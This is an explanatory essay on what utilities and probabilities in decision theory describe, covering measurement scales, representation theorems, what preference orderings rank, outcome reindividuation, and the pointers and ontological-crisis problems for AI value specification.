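# What utilities and probabilities in decision models correspond to: choices, mental states, brain states and outcomes

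## The numbers in a decision model and the question of what they describe

Decision theory, which is used in philosophy, economics and psychology, studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and desires. Its best-known version, expected utility theory, describes an agent with a ranking of options from better to worse (a preference ordering), a number for how much the agent values each possible result (a utility), and a number for how likely the agent thinks each possibility is (a probability). Most of the central theorems about these numbers date from the 1920s to the 1960s, but what the numbers describe is still disputed. Someone who writes "utility 5" beside a possible result may be making a claim about what a person would choose, her state of mind, her brain, or how good the result is, and one of these claims can be true while another is false.

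### An umbrella, in numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces its subject with the example of a person about to set out on a long walk. She would rather not carry an umbrella in sunshine, but she would rather have one if it rains. A decision theorist sorts her situation into states, acts and outcomes. States are ways the world might be that she does not control, in this case rain or no rain. Outcomes are what she may end up with, which here means being dry but encumbered, wet, or dry with her hands free. Acts are her options, and the model treats each one as a rule that gives an outcome for each state. In the model, leaving the umbrella at home is just the rule "wet if it rains, dry and free if it doesn't".

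With a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, the whole problem fits in a small table.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | encumbered, dry: 5 | encumbered, dry: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | free, dry: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, if *A*(*s*) is the outcome of act *A* in state *s*, *P* is the probability function and *u* the utility function:

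EU(*A*) = *P*(*s*₁) · *u*(*A*(*s*₁)) + *P*(*s*₂) · *u*(*A*(*s*₂)) + …, with one term for every state.

Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The rule is to prefer the act with the higher sum, so she should take it. (The calculation uses the same probability of rain for both acts. That is safe with umbrellas, which do not affect the weather. Where the act does bear on the state, theorists disagree about which probability belongs in the formula.)

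The utilities 5, 0 and 10 are partly arbitrary, but more than the order of the outcomes matters. Suppose we replace them with 4, 2 and 8, which keeps the three outcomes in the same order. Taking the umbrella now has a utility of 4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. This happens because carrying an umbrella was halfway between the worst and best outcomes in the original numbers, but is only a third of the way up in the new ones. Leaving the umbrella is better whenever the probability of dry weather is greater than that fraction, and 0.4 is less than a half but more than a third.

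Doubling the original numbers and adding 3 to each gives 13, 3 and 23. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 13 and leaving it has 11, so the advice is still to take it. The same holds for any other positive multiplier and any other added constant.

### Four kinds of scale

The utilities therefore give more information than a ranking, but less than the numbers would if taken literally. Measurement theory describes this by distinguishing types of scale, and much of the later argument about what utilities and probabilities correspond to depends on that distinction. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott 2024) explains that a scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers leave the represented facts unchanged.

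| Scale | Changes that make no difference | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keep the order | the order | Mohs hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | the order and the ratios of differences | temperature in °C or °F |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | ratios as well | length |
| Absolute | none | everything | the number of people in a room |

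It is easy to read too much into a ratio of two temperatures, because the ratio can change with the scale. The hottest day on record in Australia reached 50.7 °C, more than double the Antarctic record of 19.8 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two records are about 123 and 68, and 123 is less than twice 68. But both scales put the Australian record about halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water, so that comparison does describe the temperature itself. Ratios of lengths don't depend on the unit, because every ordinary ruler puts its zero at no length at all. A plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches.

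Most decision theorists place utility on an interval scale, like temperature, so the utilities of 10 and 5 don't mean that the walker values being dry and free twice as much as carrying the umbrella, and the 0 for getting wet doesn't mean that getting wet is neutral. It is meaningful, however, that carrying the umbrella lies halfway between the other two outcomes.

Probabilities can be rescaled, although they look more like an absolute scale because certainty usually gets 1. Forecasters multiply them all by 100, and if the walker did the same, her sums would be 500 and 400, in the same order as before. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a paper on when two sets of numbers describe the same psychology, argues from this kind of case that degrees of belief belong on a ratio scale and that using 1 for certainty is a choice of unit.

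Elliott adds that even "twice as long" rests on the convention that we add the numbers of two rods when we lay them end to end. We could multiply them instead, as on Elliott's invented "schmeter" scale, where 1 metre is 2 schmeters, 2 metres is 4 and 4 metres is 16. This scale keeps all the information about length, but doubling a rod's length squares its number. A ratio is informative only once we have settled how the numbers combine. Laying rods end to end is an obvious physical operation to start from, but it is far less clear what the operation would be for beliefs and desires. Elliott favours an approach based on how beliefs and desires jointly determine preference, much as temperature and humidity jointly determine how uncomfortable a room is.

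### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem in decision theory shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and utilities such that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The theorem does not show that she has these numbers in mind, that she calculates with them, or that no other system of numbers would fit her preferences equally well.

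The philosopher Frank Ramsey outlined a theorem of this kind in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954. Both theorems derive numbers for belief and desire from preferences, but Elliott argues that this does not show that belief and desire are made out of preferences. One can also construct measures of mass and velocity from an ordering of objects by momentum, and nobody infers that mass depends on momentum for its existence. Nor does being able to represent someone as having certain beliefs and desires show that they have them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that being able to represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it a human teller.

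### What a preference is, and what the numbers add

The first question of interpretation is what a preference is. On the behavioural interpretation, saying that the walker prefers taking the umbrella describes what she chooses or would choose. On the mentalistic interpretation, it describes an attitude, roughly a judgement that taking the umbrella is better, which helps to cause her choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists hold the mentalistic view, while the behavioural view is popular among economists, who call it revealed preference.

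The two interpretations differ when someone has not made up her mind. Suppose she is asked whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. If forced to choose, she will, and on the behavioural interpretation that choice is enough for a preference, whereas if a preference is a judgement, she may have none. Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both interpretations and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have quite different underlying causes.

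The other question is whether the probabilities and utilities explain the preferences or only summarise them. Realists hold that a credence (a degree of belief) and a utility are psychological quantities that help determine what the agent prefers. Constructivists hold that the preferences come first, and that credences and utilities are a way of describing the pattern in them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes the two camps as using the same formula but disagreeing about which side of it explains the other.

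Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, takes a blow to the head and wakes with the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but, by stipulation, with his own preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in peril and is confident that a certain plan would put her there, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe, and acts on that preference. Since his preferences have not changed, a representation theorem still yields the old Holmes's probabilities and utilities. For a realist, those numbers no longer describe his beliefs and desires. A constructivist has to say that the story describes nothing, because Holmes has no credences or utilities beyond his preferences, so the blow had nothing to change. A realist might also doubt that belief and desire could be so completely disconnected from preference, but that doubt relies on a claim about psychology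 that the theorem does not supply.

Writers often use one pair of labels both for the question of what preferences are and for the question of whether credences and utilities are psychologically real. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, uses "mentalistic" for the view that credences and utilities are psychologically real and "behaviouristic" for the view that they merely represent preferences. These views are also called realism and constructivism. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, contrast the view that preferences, beliefs and all other mental states redescribe dispositions to behave with the view that they are all as real as electrons. Using one pair of labels is convenient, but it hides mixed positions. Meacham and Weisberg, for example, take preferences to encode dispositions to behave, but treat degrees of belief and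 desire as something for empirical psychology to investigate. One could equally hold that each preference is a genuine judgement and that the numbers only summarise many such judgements.

### The facts that might make the numbers true

Suppose someone reports that the walker's credence in rain is 0.6 and that carrying the umbrella lies halfway up her utility scale. The report might be true because of how she is disposed to choose: she would take the umbrella whenever she thought rain more likely than not, leave it when she thought rain less likely, and make particular choices in many other situations she will never face. It might instead be true because of her state of mind, meaning how confident she is and how much she wants each outcome. Or it might be true because of activity or structure in her brain, which may be the same thing as her state of mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision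 Theory* suggests that credences are probably "patterns of synaptic interconnection", identified by the role they normally play in relation to evidence and behaviour.

The remaining possibility is that the numbers describe the outcomes and not the decision maker. When Pascal and Fermat discussed gambling in the seventeenth century, the quantity to maximise was money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli gave a reason to think that money was the wrong quantity. A ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing is worth 10,000 ducats on average, and a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 for it, but a pauper may not. The prizes and chances are the same for both men, so the value that guides their choices must also depend on who is choosing. Some versions of the idea that the numbers describe outcomes survive this objection. The philosopher John Broome reads utilities as measuring how good outcomes objectively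 are, and probabilities can be read as objective chances rather than anyone's beliefs. These readings fit the formula, as would any quantities with the right structure.

The choice among these candidates affects what one can do with the theory, including how it explains choices. If utilities and credences are causes, then "she took it because she thought rain likely and hates getting wet" identifies what caused her choice. If they summarise her preferences, the same sentence shows how this choice fits a pattern with her others. That is a different kind of explanation, but it still has some value. Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports the argument that such a pattern makes an agent more intelligible.

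A good summary of someone's preferences will predict further choices of the same sort whether or not the numbers correspond to anything in her head. Predictions are harder to justify when circumstances change. If a new forecast puts the probability of rain at 0.2, we expect the walker to leave the umbrella behind, since doing so has an expected utility of 8, against 5 for taking it. This assumes that the forecast changed her credence but not her utilities. A realist can explain why the two should vary separately, but someone who has only the summary needs another reason to expect it.

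Thoma finds that realism and constructivism differ most sharply in the advice they can give. A realist can tell the walker to calculate expected utility from her confidence and her desires, provided that she has access to them. For a constructivist, that instruction is empty, because if the walker's preferences already meet the conditions of the theorem, she maximises expected utility by acting on them, and if they do not, she has no utility function to maximise. A constructivist can only advise her to have coherent preferences. Okasha concludes that the reading on which credences and utilities are psychologically real serves description better, and that normative work needs the rival reading, even though Thoma's contrast might seem to favour realism for normative purposes.

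### Describing agents, judging them, and saying what an agent is

Theorists also disagree about what kind of claim they are making when they apply the expected utility formula to a person. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* lists a descriptive reading, on which ordinary agents usually conform to the formula; a normative reading, on which rational agents ought to conform to it; and a constitutive reading, on which conforming to it is part of being an agent at all. These readings are independent of the questions about preference and about the numbers, so a realist, for instance, may accept any of them.

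The readings have different implications when someone breaks the rule. If the walker has the probabilities and utilities in the first table but leaves the umbrella at home, then on the descriptive reading she is a minor counterexample, and enough people like her would refute the theory. On the normative reading, she has made a mistake and the theory stands, which is why evidence that people often fail to maximise expected utility does not settle whether they should. On the constitutive reading, the first thing to doubt is the table, because her choice suggests that those may never have been her utilities.

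Thoma also distinguishes normative claims from guidance. An act can be rational by the standard of expected utility even if the agent calculated nothing. If people are bad at the arithmetic, they may do better with rules of thumb, so a correct standard for judging choices could be a poor method for making them.

The constitutive reading comes from the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can work out what someone believes and wants from their actions only if we assume that their attitudes are largely rational. If expected utility theory supplies the standard of rationality, then, as Thoma observes, people who violate its conditions are unintelligible, and an interpreter cannot rely on conditions that most people fail to meet most of the time.

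## What a preference ordering ranks: outcomes, acts and propositions

Any claim that a person's preferences violate the conditions of expected utility theory depends on an assumption about what the person is ranking. The walker with the umbrella might be ranking outcomes (being wet), acts (leaving the umbrella at home) or propositions, which are claims that can be true or false (that it will rain). The best-known theorems use four different kinds of object, and someone who can make the comparisons one theorem requires may be unable to make those another requires.

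### Lotteries, acts, gambles and news

In the system that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, a person ranks lotteries, which Gaifman and Liu (2017) describe in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* as gambles on goods with objective probabilities. The walker would have to compare carrying an umbrella for certain with, for example, an even chance of being wet or being dry with her hands free. With the utilities in the umbrella table, she would be indifferent between the two. The chances are part of the lottery, so her ranking doesn't depend on her own opinion about the weather, and we could not infer her credence in rain even from a complete ranking of lotteries.

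Savage did not assume any probabilities. In his system a person ranks acts, and almost any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. With two states and three outcomes there are 3 × 3 = 9 acts, of which the walker can perform two. She also has to rank the other seven, including one that leaves her wet if the sun shines and dry with her hands free if it rains. With ten states and ten outcomes there are ten billion acts, and Savage's proof needs infinitely many states.

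Any outcome must be able to be paired with any state, so the states cannot include facts about which outcome occurs or which act the agent performs. Elliott points out that Savage's agent therefore has no credences about these facts. The walker has a credence that it will rain, but none that she will get wet or that she will take the umbrella. Some theorists consider this an advantage of the system, and others consider it a defect.

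Ramsey has people rank simpler objects, two-way gambles of the form "this outcome if the proposition is true, that outcome otherwise", such as "wet if it rains, dry and free otherwise". His outcomes are very detailed, though. Each is a complete way for the world to be, or complete except for one question that the agent does not care about. Elliott allows only gambles whose conditions make no difference to the value of their outcomes, because otherwise two gambles with the same prizes and equally likely conditions could differ in value. For example, a cold drink is worth more in a heatwave than in a snowstorm, so "a cold drink if there is a heatwave, nothing otherwise" can be worth more than the same gamble on an equally likely snowstorm. He considers the framework far too limited for a general theory of decision, because most options have more than two or three possible outcomes, but sufficient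 for measuring belief, which requires only some of a person's preferences.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory dates from 1965, dropped the division into acts, states and outcomes. In his theory a person ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. To rank *p* above *q* is to hold that, in his words, "p would be better news than q". The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true:

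des(*p*) = *P*(*p*₁ | *p*) · des(*p*₁) + *P*(*p*₂ | *p*) · des(*p*₂) + …

Suppose the walker thinks she is equally likely to take or leave the umbrella, whatever the weather. The news that it will rain then has a desirability of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and the news that it will stay dry has 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5. If she becomes certain that she will take the umbrella, both desirabilities are 5 and the forecast no longer matters to her. Jeffrey's agent therefore needs credences about her own acts, which Savage's agent cannot have. She must also rank many things that nobody could choose, such as rain. Jeffrey treats a decision as a choice among the few propositions the agent can make true.

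### Acts that give the same outcome in every state

Savage's system ranks outcomes by ranking acts. The walker prefers being dry and free to being wet if she prefers an act that leaves her dry and free in every state to one that leaves her wet in every state. The proof therefore requires a constant act for every outcome, which is an act that produces that outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu note that Savage never states this assumption outright and that several theorists, beginning with Peter Fishburn in 1970, have found it hard to believe.

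One of Savage's examples shows the difficulty. A man is finishing an omelet. The bowl holds five good eggs, and a sixth egg, still unbroken, may be rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. The constant act for "six-egg omelet" would have to produce a good six-egg omelet even in the state where the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu describe a traveller who chooses the plane over the train and finds at the airport that the flight is cancelled. The constant act for "arriving on time by plane" would have to produce that outcome even in the state where the flight is cancelled.

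Gaifman and Liu object that the cook must take a miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside ordinary possibilities, and that being able to imagine it is not enough. A defender of Savage could reply that the other state need only contain something as valuable as the omelet, not the omelet itself. But then the cook must know what, in a world where the sixth egg is rotten, would be exactly as good as a six-egg omelet is in a world where that egg is good. This requires comparing outcomes across states, and the constant acts were supposed to provide that comparison.

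Gaifman and Liu prove that Savage's system needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, to give a utility to every outcome that some act could produce with more than zero probability. The result covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which they consider sufficient for any real decision. Many of the hypothetical acts that the system still uses are easier to conceive than constant acts. One such act gives the cook a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with nothing extra to wash in either case. He has no way to guarantee this, since testing the egg by breaking it into a saucer leaves a saucer to wash, but each result could happen in the state that the act pairs it with.

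According to *State-Dependent Utilities*, the probabilities we derive from someone's preferences can also change depending on which outcomes we treat as constant, and therefore on which acts count as constant.

### How finely to describe an outcome

All of these systems leave the modeller to decide when two outcomes count as the same. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a case from the economist Amartya Sen in which this decision matters. A friend offers you a choice of two fruits and will keep the one you leave. You would take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But if the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. If the outcomes are just the three fruits, your preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, the condition that someone who prefers A to B and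 B to C must also prefer A to C.

Few people would call you irrational. You care about what your friend gets, so the description of each outcome should include it. Your three choices then involve six outcomes, such as "small apple for me, big apple for my friend" and "small apple for me, orange for my friend". Each of the six appears in only one choice, so your preferences don't form a circle.

But this method would have worked whatever you had chosen. If every outcome's description includes the rejected alternative, no outcome appears in two different choices, so some transitive ordering will always fit your choices.

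Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, used this problem against a view of rationality named after David Hume. He defines Humeans as believing that no preference is irrational on its own. Moderate Humeans add that some patterns of preference are irrational, including intransitive ones. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. If we divide "home" into a cowardly and a non-cowardly version, Maurice has a transitive ranking, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

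*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) applies the same method to preferences that are harder to defend. Herb is choosing shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of certain shares when certain others are on offer. Dividing "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" makes his preferences transitive too. If this is allowed, transitivity rules out no preferences, and the view that rationality is only a matter of consistency loses its content.

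Broome answers that rationality sometimes requires indifference. If two outcomes do not differ in any way that could justify a preference, a rational person must be indifferent between them. (In another version of his answer, they count as a single outcome.) In his view, only a difference in how good the outcomes are can justify a preference. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, that makes staying at home worse, and Maurice may treat the two versions of home differently. A Fiat share presumably brings the same return whatever the alternative was, so Herb must be indifferent between his two versions of Fiat. He ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom, so his preferences are intransitive again. Transitivity regains its content, but only with a rule that forbids particular preferences, which no Humean can accept. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either become extreme,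 allowing any pattern of practical preferences, or stop being Humeans.

Filipović doubts that anyone can say which differences justify a preference without already knowing which preferences are rational. Suppose Maurice's reason is instead that, if he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down a trip to them. It is hard to say whether that feeling makes staying at home worse in Broome's sense. If it does, Herb's hatred of certain pairings seems to qualify too. If it doesn't, Maurice may ask why he should be rational if that means giving up an option he values more.

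James Dreier tried to save the moderate view in 1996 by considering preferences that nobody could act on. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", because in that choice the alternative to home would be mountaineering. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like that better than the mountains. Dreier counts his preferences as transitive if he would and intransitive if he would not. Filipović replies that Herb can easily have the matching imaginary preferences, so he passes the test as well. Mamou argues that some reasonable people fail the test. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but her reason is that being in Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer any version of home to the mountains. Mamou acknowledges that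 Dreier could test every such imaginary comparison instead of just one, but that would require much more of the agent.

Mamou denies that the theory ever permitted free redescription. Savage said that a description of the world must "leave no relevant aspect undescribed", and if everything that matters to the agent is in the description from the start, nobody can add a convenient detail later. On this view, we need a separate theory to judge whether a description is adequate. Filipović answers that the pairing of shares does matter to Herb, so Mamou's rule permits his redescription unless the separate theory excludes his reasons, in which case that theory, rather than the rule, blocks the redescription. He would rather give up finer descriptions and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

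These arguments are mostly about whether Maurice and Herb are rational. The problem looks less serious if the aim is to describe them accurately. Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he cares that home was the alternative to the mountains. If he had not noticed the circle, or had noticed and did not mind, the coarse description is accurate and his preferences are intransitive. Herb's feelings may be foolish, but if he has them, a description that leaves them out is inaccurate. On this approach, three choices alone no longer show whether a person's preferences are transitive. We also need to know what the person cares about, and some of the relevant evidence concerns comparisons that no experimenter could offer as a choice.

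### One man under two names

A description can include everything a person cares about and still refer to things in a way she would not recognise. *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1* (Mahtani, 2017) contains an example about George Orwell, whose real name was Eric Blair. "George Orwell is an author" and "Eric Blair is an author" are true in exactly the same possible worlds, since they are about the same man. But a rational person who has never heard that Orwell was Blair may be certain of the first and doubt the second. Philosophers call a context opaque if swapping two names for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Reports of what people believe and want are standard examples.

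A person's preferences can depend on how she thinks of an event. Suppose a reader would love to have dinner with George Orwell but would pay to avoid dinner with Eric Blair, whom she knows only as a name on a guest list. She doesn't know that they are the same man. If outcomes are physical events, she has given one outcome two utilities. Her preferences are consistent if outcomes are events as she conceives them, because the two dinners are then different outcomes.

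The four frameworks differ in how easily they can allow for this. Savage's outcomes are items on a list, so a modeller can list the dinner twice. Jeffrey's propositions are usually sets of possible worlds, and both descriptions of the dinner pick out the same set. Separating them would require adding "worlds" in which Orwell is not Blair. A person can coherently believe in such worlds, but they are not ways the world could have been. Mahtani lists other candidates from the philosophy of language, including structured propositions, objects resembling sentences, and guises under which a person thinks of a thing. Even logically equivalent sentences cause difficulty, because someone may be confident that John likes Mary but unsure about a convoluted sentence that is true in exactly the same cases.

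Mahtani argues that opacity also affects principles that use credences, such as the principle that one act is morally better than another if it gives everyone better prospects. Suppose nobody knows which of two women, Ann and Beth, is taller. One act gives 10 to the taller and nothing to the shorter, and another gives 4 to each. If we describe the women by name, each has an expected 5 from the first act and 4 from the second, so the first act gives everyone better prospects. But if we describe them as "the taller" and "the shorter", the first act gives the shorter nothing instead of 4, so it no longer gives everyone better prospects. The principle therefore implies that the first act is better under one pair of descriptions but doesn't rank the acts under the other, although the people and the payments are the same.

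All this favours describing outcomes as the agent conceives them. But the reader who wants to dine with Orwell wants more than to believe she is doing so. If the guest were an impostor, she would not have got what she wanted, even if she never found out.

### When the picture of the world is wrong

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people want, turns this tension into a general problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) models a person as an expected utility maximiser whose utilities depend mostly on latent variables. These are things she infers from her senses but does not directly observe, such as trees, other people and whether those people are happy. She wants strangers to be happy, including some she will never meet and whose happiness her choices will never affect. Her choices therefore can't show how much she cares about these last strangers,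 and she may never learn whether they are happy.

A person's utilities are about the things in her picture of the world, not about her own estimates. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low when the pictures include mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that stay out of the news. A system that took her rankings at face value would conclude that she prefers unreported massacres to reported ones. Her utilities are not simply about physics either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The things in her picture may not even exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy in fact, not just in that person's opinion. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, the variables in such a picture correspond to. There is probably no answer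 for ghosts, but there is a plausible one for trees, because trees form a repeating pattern that helps anyone who recognises it to make predictions, including someone with a very different picture of the world.

In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski considers the reply that a world without ghosts is no problem for this person, since it has no unhappy ghosts in it. Demski changes the example so that the person is honest, works hard and doesn't murder relatives in order to please their ancestors' ghosts. On learning that there are no ghosts, the person might keep these values without the old reason, or drop them and keep only what never depended on ghosts, such as enjoying beauty and dancing. The person might also keep some and drop others, perhaps by asking which would have seemed right anyway. If the person's existing attitudes determine which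 response is correct, the utilities were well defined all along, and ghosts were only part of how the person explained them. Demski thinks the hard case is someone who would respond in some way but does not trust that response in advance. There is then a fact about what the person would do, but it is unclear whether we can infer from that fact what the earlier utilities were about.

Many cases are less extreme than ghosts. People often talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Someone who wants to end depression has a utility for a variable that may not exist as such. Demski thinks the wish is still about something, and not just about whatever the person happens to believe. A person can regard an expert as a better judge of who is depressed, even if the expert's theory has no single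 variable of that name. On this proposal, what the utility refers to depends partly on what the person would accept as a more accurate account of the same thing.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had earlier considered an artificial agent that replaces its picture of the world altogether. The agent at first knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new picture may not include them. The goal then has no clear meaning until someone translates it. Defining the goal by the agent's sensations would avoid the problem, because the possible sensations stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because the designers care about the region of space and the sensations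 are only evidence about it, which is much the same reason that Wentworth gives.

De Blanc's method is to build a map from the new picture to the old one. The map φ takes each new state *s* to a probability distribution over the old states *t*, and the new utility of *s* is the average of the old utilities:

*U*_new(*s*) = sum over all *t* of φ(*t* | *s*) · *U*_old(*t*)

To choose φ, de Blanc also constructs a map in the other direction and looks for the pair of maps that makes each picture match the other most closely. If we translate a new state into the old picture, work out what an action would do there, and translate the result back, it should be close to what the new picture predicts. The two pictures should also predict similar sensations. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and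 uses a computer program to search for the maps that minimize the total mismatch.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best result from ten runs of the program, the new ends correspond to the old ends, the second place to the old second and the fourth to the old third. The middle place is divided almost equally between the old second and third places. The right end gets a utility of 1 and the other places get 0, as most people would expect.

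The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places. The same map would then give the fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place about a half. Nothing in the agent's original preferences implied that the middle place was worth half as much. The figure comes from de Blanc's rule that the map should depend only on the structure of the two pictures. The rule is reasonable, but it adds something to those preferences. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it becomes impractical for large models. It also picks the best available translation even when every translation is poor, which is a drawback in cases like that of the ghosts. Demski would prefer a method that detects when no good translation exists.

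### Doing without complete worlds

The difficulty may come from assuming that a utility function must apply to complete descriptions of the world. Demski (2020) calls this assumption "reductive utility" in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. On this view, a possible world is a complete arrangement of basic physical stuff, a utility function gives each world a number, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. Someone who cares about beauty then needs a utility function that can calculate beauty from an arrangement of particles, and a change in fundamental physics changes what the function applies to.

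Demski prefers the version of Jeffrey's theory that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns desirabilities directly to propositions, without requiring complete worlds. Every proposition may leave open a question that a further proposition could settle. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience, and a person can care about tables without having a view about quarks.

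A puzzle about a button shows how this changes what an agent has to be able to work out. Pressing the button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. If the button is never pressed, no computer could calculate the utility of the complete history by reading it day by day, because after any number of days the button might still be pressed later. But an agent can have a credence that it will press the button. Suppose it starts with a credence of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. If the first day passes without a press, its credence in never pressing the button rises to 2/3 and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, its credence is 4/5 and its expected utility is −6. The agent can keep its preferences up to date without evaluating a complete history.

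Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, agreed in a review of Demski's essay that changes in an agent's picture of the world are a problem, but thought Jeffrey's theory only hinted at a solution. The theory does not specify a language for the propositions or how their desirabilities should change as the agent learns. Kosoy also showed that the button calculation depends on a convenient choice of credences. If a randomly chosen computer program determines when somebody presses the button, no general method can compute the probability that anyone ever will. Kosoy would keep the utility function and define it over everyday things. Someone who cares about people has some model of what a person is, and can later learn from physics how people work without changing what the utility function is about.

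Demski replied that people do not have one everyday picture. They move between pictures that have little in common, such as an economist's world of individuals seeking pleasure and a hippie's world of good and bad energy, and combining what they value in each takes philosophical work. They also never finish imagining a world, because they can always add a fact they had not considered. If Demski is right, a person may have definite preferences among the propositions she has thought about without there being a complete list of outcomes to which she assigns utilities.

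## How utilities and probabilities are derived from preferences

A ranking of outcomes gives only their order, but the umbrella calculation also depends on how far up the scale each outcome lies and how likely the walker thinks rain is. Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage each found a way to recover this information from preferences among risky options. They all treat the problem as one of measurement.

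### Measuring by comparison

We can tell without numbers that one rod is longer than another, or that two rods laid end to end match a third. Elliott lists the rules that these comparisons obey. For example, the order in which we lay rods down doesn't affect their total length, and if one rod is longer than another, it stays longer when we extend both by the same amount. Addition of non-negative numbers obeys the same rules, so we can choose one rod as the unit and give every other rod a number. Longer rods get larger numbers, and two rods end to end get the sum of their numbers. If seven copies of the unit rod match a table, the table's length is 7. A proof that such numbers exist usually comes with a uniqueness result, which specifies how much choice we have in assigning them. Once we decide to represent laying rods end to end by addition, we can choose only the unit.

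Desires can't be laid end to end as lengths can, but Elliott's comparison of preference with the discomfort of a hot, humid room suggests another way to find equal steps. Suppose we can judge only how uncomfortable a room is, and we find that a room at 28 °C and 40% humidity is exactly as uncomfortable as one at 25 °C and 60%. Going from 25 to 28 °C therefore adds as much discomfort as going from 40% to 60% humidity. If a room at 31 °C and 40% is also exactly as uncomfortable as one at 28 °C and 60%, going from 28 to 31 °C adds that same amount. The two temperature steps then add equal discomfort, and we could establish this without a thermometer.

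Elliott distinguishes measurement in this sense, which explains what the numbers stand for, from finding out what someone believes. If each rod in a long row is longer than the one before it by too little to notice, neighbouring rods will look equal even though the last is much longer than the first. We attribute this to the limits of our eyesight and keep the theory of length. Similarly, a person's unreliable answers to questions about gambles need not show that her credences have no numerical structure.

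### Ramsey's method

Ramsey assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He admitted that this theory was "now universally discarded", but he thought it close enough to the truth for deliberate choices, much as Newtonian mechanics is useful though false. *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) reconstructs his method of deriving utilities and probabilities from his rather sketchy remarks. A person's attitude to a gamble depends on both how much she wants the prizes and how likely she thinks they are, so a single preference leaves two unknowns. To separate them, Ramsey looked for a proposition whose probability cancels out.

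Suppose the walker prefers one prize, which we can call the best, to another, which we can call the worst. A coin is about to land, and she does not care how it lands except for what she might win. We ask her to compare "best if heads, worst otherwise" with "worst if heads, best otherwise". If she is indifferent, and *h* is her credence in heads, then

*h* · *u*(best) + (1 − *h*) · *u*(worst) = *h* · *u*(worst) + (1 − *h*) · *u*(best).

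Since the two prizes differ in utility, the only solution is *h* = ½. We did not have to assume that the coin is fair or that she has ever thought about its probability.

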